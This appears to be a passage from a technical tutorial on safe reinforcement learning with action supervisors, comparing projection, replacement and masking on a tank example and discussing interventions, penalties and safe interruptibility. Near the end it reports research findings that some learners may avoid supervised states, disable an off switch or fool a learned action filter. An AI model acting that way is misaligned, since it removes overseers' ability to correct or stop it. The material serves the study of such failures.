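The main version of replacement picked a random approved action, which spreads exploration over everything the supervisor allows, while projection concentrates it at the boundary. In the tank, for example, projection changes every proposal above 5 to 5. A projected action can also leave fewer options for the next step. If the supervisor projects to q = 5 at 88 cm and the worst disturbance follows, the level reaches 94 cm, where the only approved action is q = 3. If it instead replaces the proposal with q = 4, the same disturbance brings the level to 93 cm, where the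 policy can choose anything from 2 to about 3.3. In the benchmark, small numerical errors at the boundary also sometimes left the projection problem without a solution.

This ranking is tentative because both tasks reward staying near a balance point well inside the safe set, so safety and performance rarely conflict. Masking was also at a disadvantage with continuous actions, because the version tested could only allow a box-shaped range centred on the full range of actions. With discrete actions, masking was easy to implement and performed well.

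### What the learner records

After the supervisor intervenes, the learning algorithm can store the action the policy proposed, the action the plant received, or both. Krasowski and colleagues tested four options. The table shows what the algorithm would store under each if the tank policy proposes 6, the supervisor executes 5, and the reward is 5.

| Option | Stored data |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | 6, with reward 5 |
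| Proposed action and penalty | 6, with reward 5 minus a penalty |
| Executed action | 5, with reward 5 |
| Both | 6 with the penalised reward, and 5 with reward 5 |

Storing the proposed action matches the theorem because it treats the supervisor as part of the plant, but it also teaches the learner that 6 is as good as 5. The penalty corrects this. On the quadrotor, it gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. The penalised learners also received higher rewards on average than the unsupervised ones.

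In theory, the penalty costs nothing, because the best safe policy can propose only approved actions and never has to pay it.

Data stored with the executed action describes the plant correctly, but the policy might never have chosen that action. This is a problem for algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the current policy generated the data. With projection and discrete PPO on the pendulum, policies trained on executed actions needed the supervisor in 28% of test steps, compared with 3% for those trained on their own proposals. Averaged over all the algorithms, storing executed actions helped with projection and hurt with replacement, which changes actions more. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and storing executed actions alone only when the algorithm can learn from another policy's data.

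### Why projection can stall a policy

In the tank, suppose the best inflow is 4.5, the reward is −(q − 4.5)², and the policy proposes 8. The supervisor executes 5, so the reward is −0.25. Proposals of 6 and 7 would earn the same reward, because the supervisor would execute 5 for those too. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

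An algorithm such as TD3 improves its policy by following the slope of a critic, the learned estimate of each action's value. The true value is flat between 6 and 8, so with an exact critic the policy would keep proposing 8 and the plant would keep receiving 5, although 4.5 is better and safe.

Engineers can set up the calculation in two ways. In the usual one, the supervisor belongs to the environment, and the critic has to learn about the flat region from data. Its errors can help here, because an inexact critic usually has some slope. The alternative is to make the supervisor the last step of the policy and differentiate through it:

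> change in value per unit of proposal = (change in value per unit of executed action) × (change in executed action per unit of proposal)

For proposals above 5, the second factor is zero, so the policy gets no gradient even from a good critic. With several actuators, only the gradient component perpendicular to the boundary is zero, so updates can move the policy along the boundary but not back inside it.

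Markgraf and colleagues prove that placing the supervisor in the environment and placing it inside the policy have the same optimal value. The two arrangements also lead to identical updates in algorithms such as A2C, which use a stochastic policy and estimate only the value of states. With TD3, they can lead to different policies. Markgraf and colleagues trained seven policies per configuration on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. Placing the supervisor in the environment worked clearly better on all but the pendulum, where the results were close. With the supervisor inside the policy, several runs failed to converge.

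A penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction restores the slope. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 4.5 for proposing 8 and 2 for proposing 7, so the policy moves its proposals towards 5, and the ordinary reward then leads them to 4.5. If the supervisor is inside the policy, a penalty in the reward does not remove the zero factor. Markgraf and colleagues therefore trained a second critic that predicts future penalties directly from the proposals. They also tested a simpler penalty in the policy's own objective, which brings proposals only as far as the boundary. With the better of these two remedies on each task, learners with the supervisor inside the policy did at least as well as penalised learners with the supervisor in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as long to train.

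Large penalty weights made the usual arrangement much worse on the pendulum. In the navigation task, the shortest path runs close to obstacles, and every remedy slightly reduced A2C's reward. When the best action is on the boundary, a policy that explores at random will often cross it and be penalized, which can teach the policy to stay too far away.

### Repeated overrides

A policy that takes no account of its supervisor can trigger it again and again. Suppose a policy trained without a supervisor tries to keep the tank as full as possible by always proposing q = 6, and the supervisor replaces unsafe proposals with the backup controller's action. With no disturbances, the following cycle develops:

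1. At 84 cm, the supervisor approves q = 6, and the level rises to 90 cm.
2. It rejects the next four proposals. The backup controller reduces the inflow to 4, 2, 0 and −2, and the level goes to 94, 96, 96 and 94 cm.
3. It rejects five more proposals while the tank drains at 2 cm a minute, back to 84 cm.

The supervisor overrides nine out of ten proposals, the valve swings back and forth, and the average level is 91 cm. A policy trained with this supervisor in place could hold the level at 99 cm with q = 0 and trigger no overrides.

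Training with the supervisor in place removes the cycle if the reward reflects the harm it does. If the reward depends only on the tank's level, the policy will learn to keep the tank fuller, but the reward does not discourage overrides that leave the level unaffected. Engineers who care about valve wear or passenger comfort have to include those in the reward or penalise overrides.

Rao and colleagues cite such jerky interventions as a reason to build safety into the policy's own value function, as their method does.

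### Removing the supervisor after training

A policy that earns high rewards with a supervisor can be dangerous without one. Training does not correct the tank policy that proposes 8 and gets 5. If engineers remove the supervisor at 88 cm, the level will be 96 cm after one minute and 104 cm after two. The policy has also never experienced an overflow, so it has learned nothing about avoiding one.

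Oh and colleagues therefore recommend running the policy with the supervisor it was trained with. Switching to a stricter supervisor is much less dangerous because the plant stays safe, but performance may drop until the policy adapts.

Penalties make a policy less dependent on its supervisor, but the policy may still need one. In the pendulum benchmark, several penalised policies had intervention rates that rounded to zero over 30 test runs. By the 3/n rule, even if the supervisor had never intervened in those 30 runs, a policy could still need it in up to 10% of runs.

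### Which algorithms adapt to interventions

A policy should adapt to a permanent supervisor's interventions, because doing so improves performance, but adapting to a person who sometimes stops the machine can be harmful. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* illustrates this harm with a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. If the robot's algorithm treats these interruptions as part of the task, it may learn to stay indoors even in good weather.

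Q-learning does not develop this bias in the long run, because its update uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the robot was free to take it. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action the robot actually took next, so interruptions lower the value of the states where they happen. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa removes the bias.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any rule that changes a policy's actions. Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing changed its actions. Methods that search directly for the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, fully account for the changes, so they may select policies that avoid supervised states, disable an off switch or get past the check itself. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a learner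 found inputs that fooled a learned action filter. A supervisor that has itself learned from data may have errors like these to exploit, unlike a perfect supervisor.

Q-learning can also adapt to a supervisor if it stores the action it proposed, as the theorem of Oh and colleagues implies. The finding that it ignores interventions applies when it stores the action that was executed instead.

Storing the executed action causes a problem on a dangerous plant. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the learner still tries every action in every state infinitely often, which is possible only if interruptions sometimes don't happen. But a supervisor that prevents overflows has to block every unsafe action, so the table entry for q = 6 at 88 cm keeps its starting value forever. With negative rewards and a table that starts at zero, this untried action always looks best, as explained earlier, so the policy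 will keep proposing it and the supervisor will have to override it every time.

Masking avoids this by ignoring the entries for blocked actions, both when the policy chooses and when the algorithm updates the table. In the form that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the bracketed term in the Q-learning update becomes

> r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), with the maximum over approved actions a′ only

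But the untested zero for q = 6 is still in the table, so the policy would choose that action as soon as someone removed the mask.
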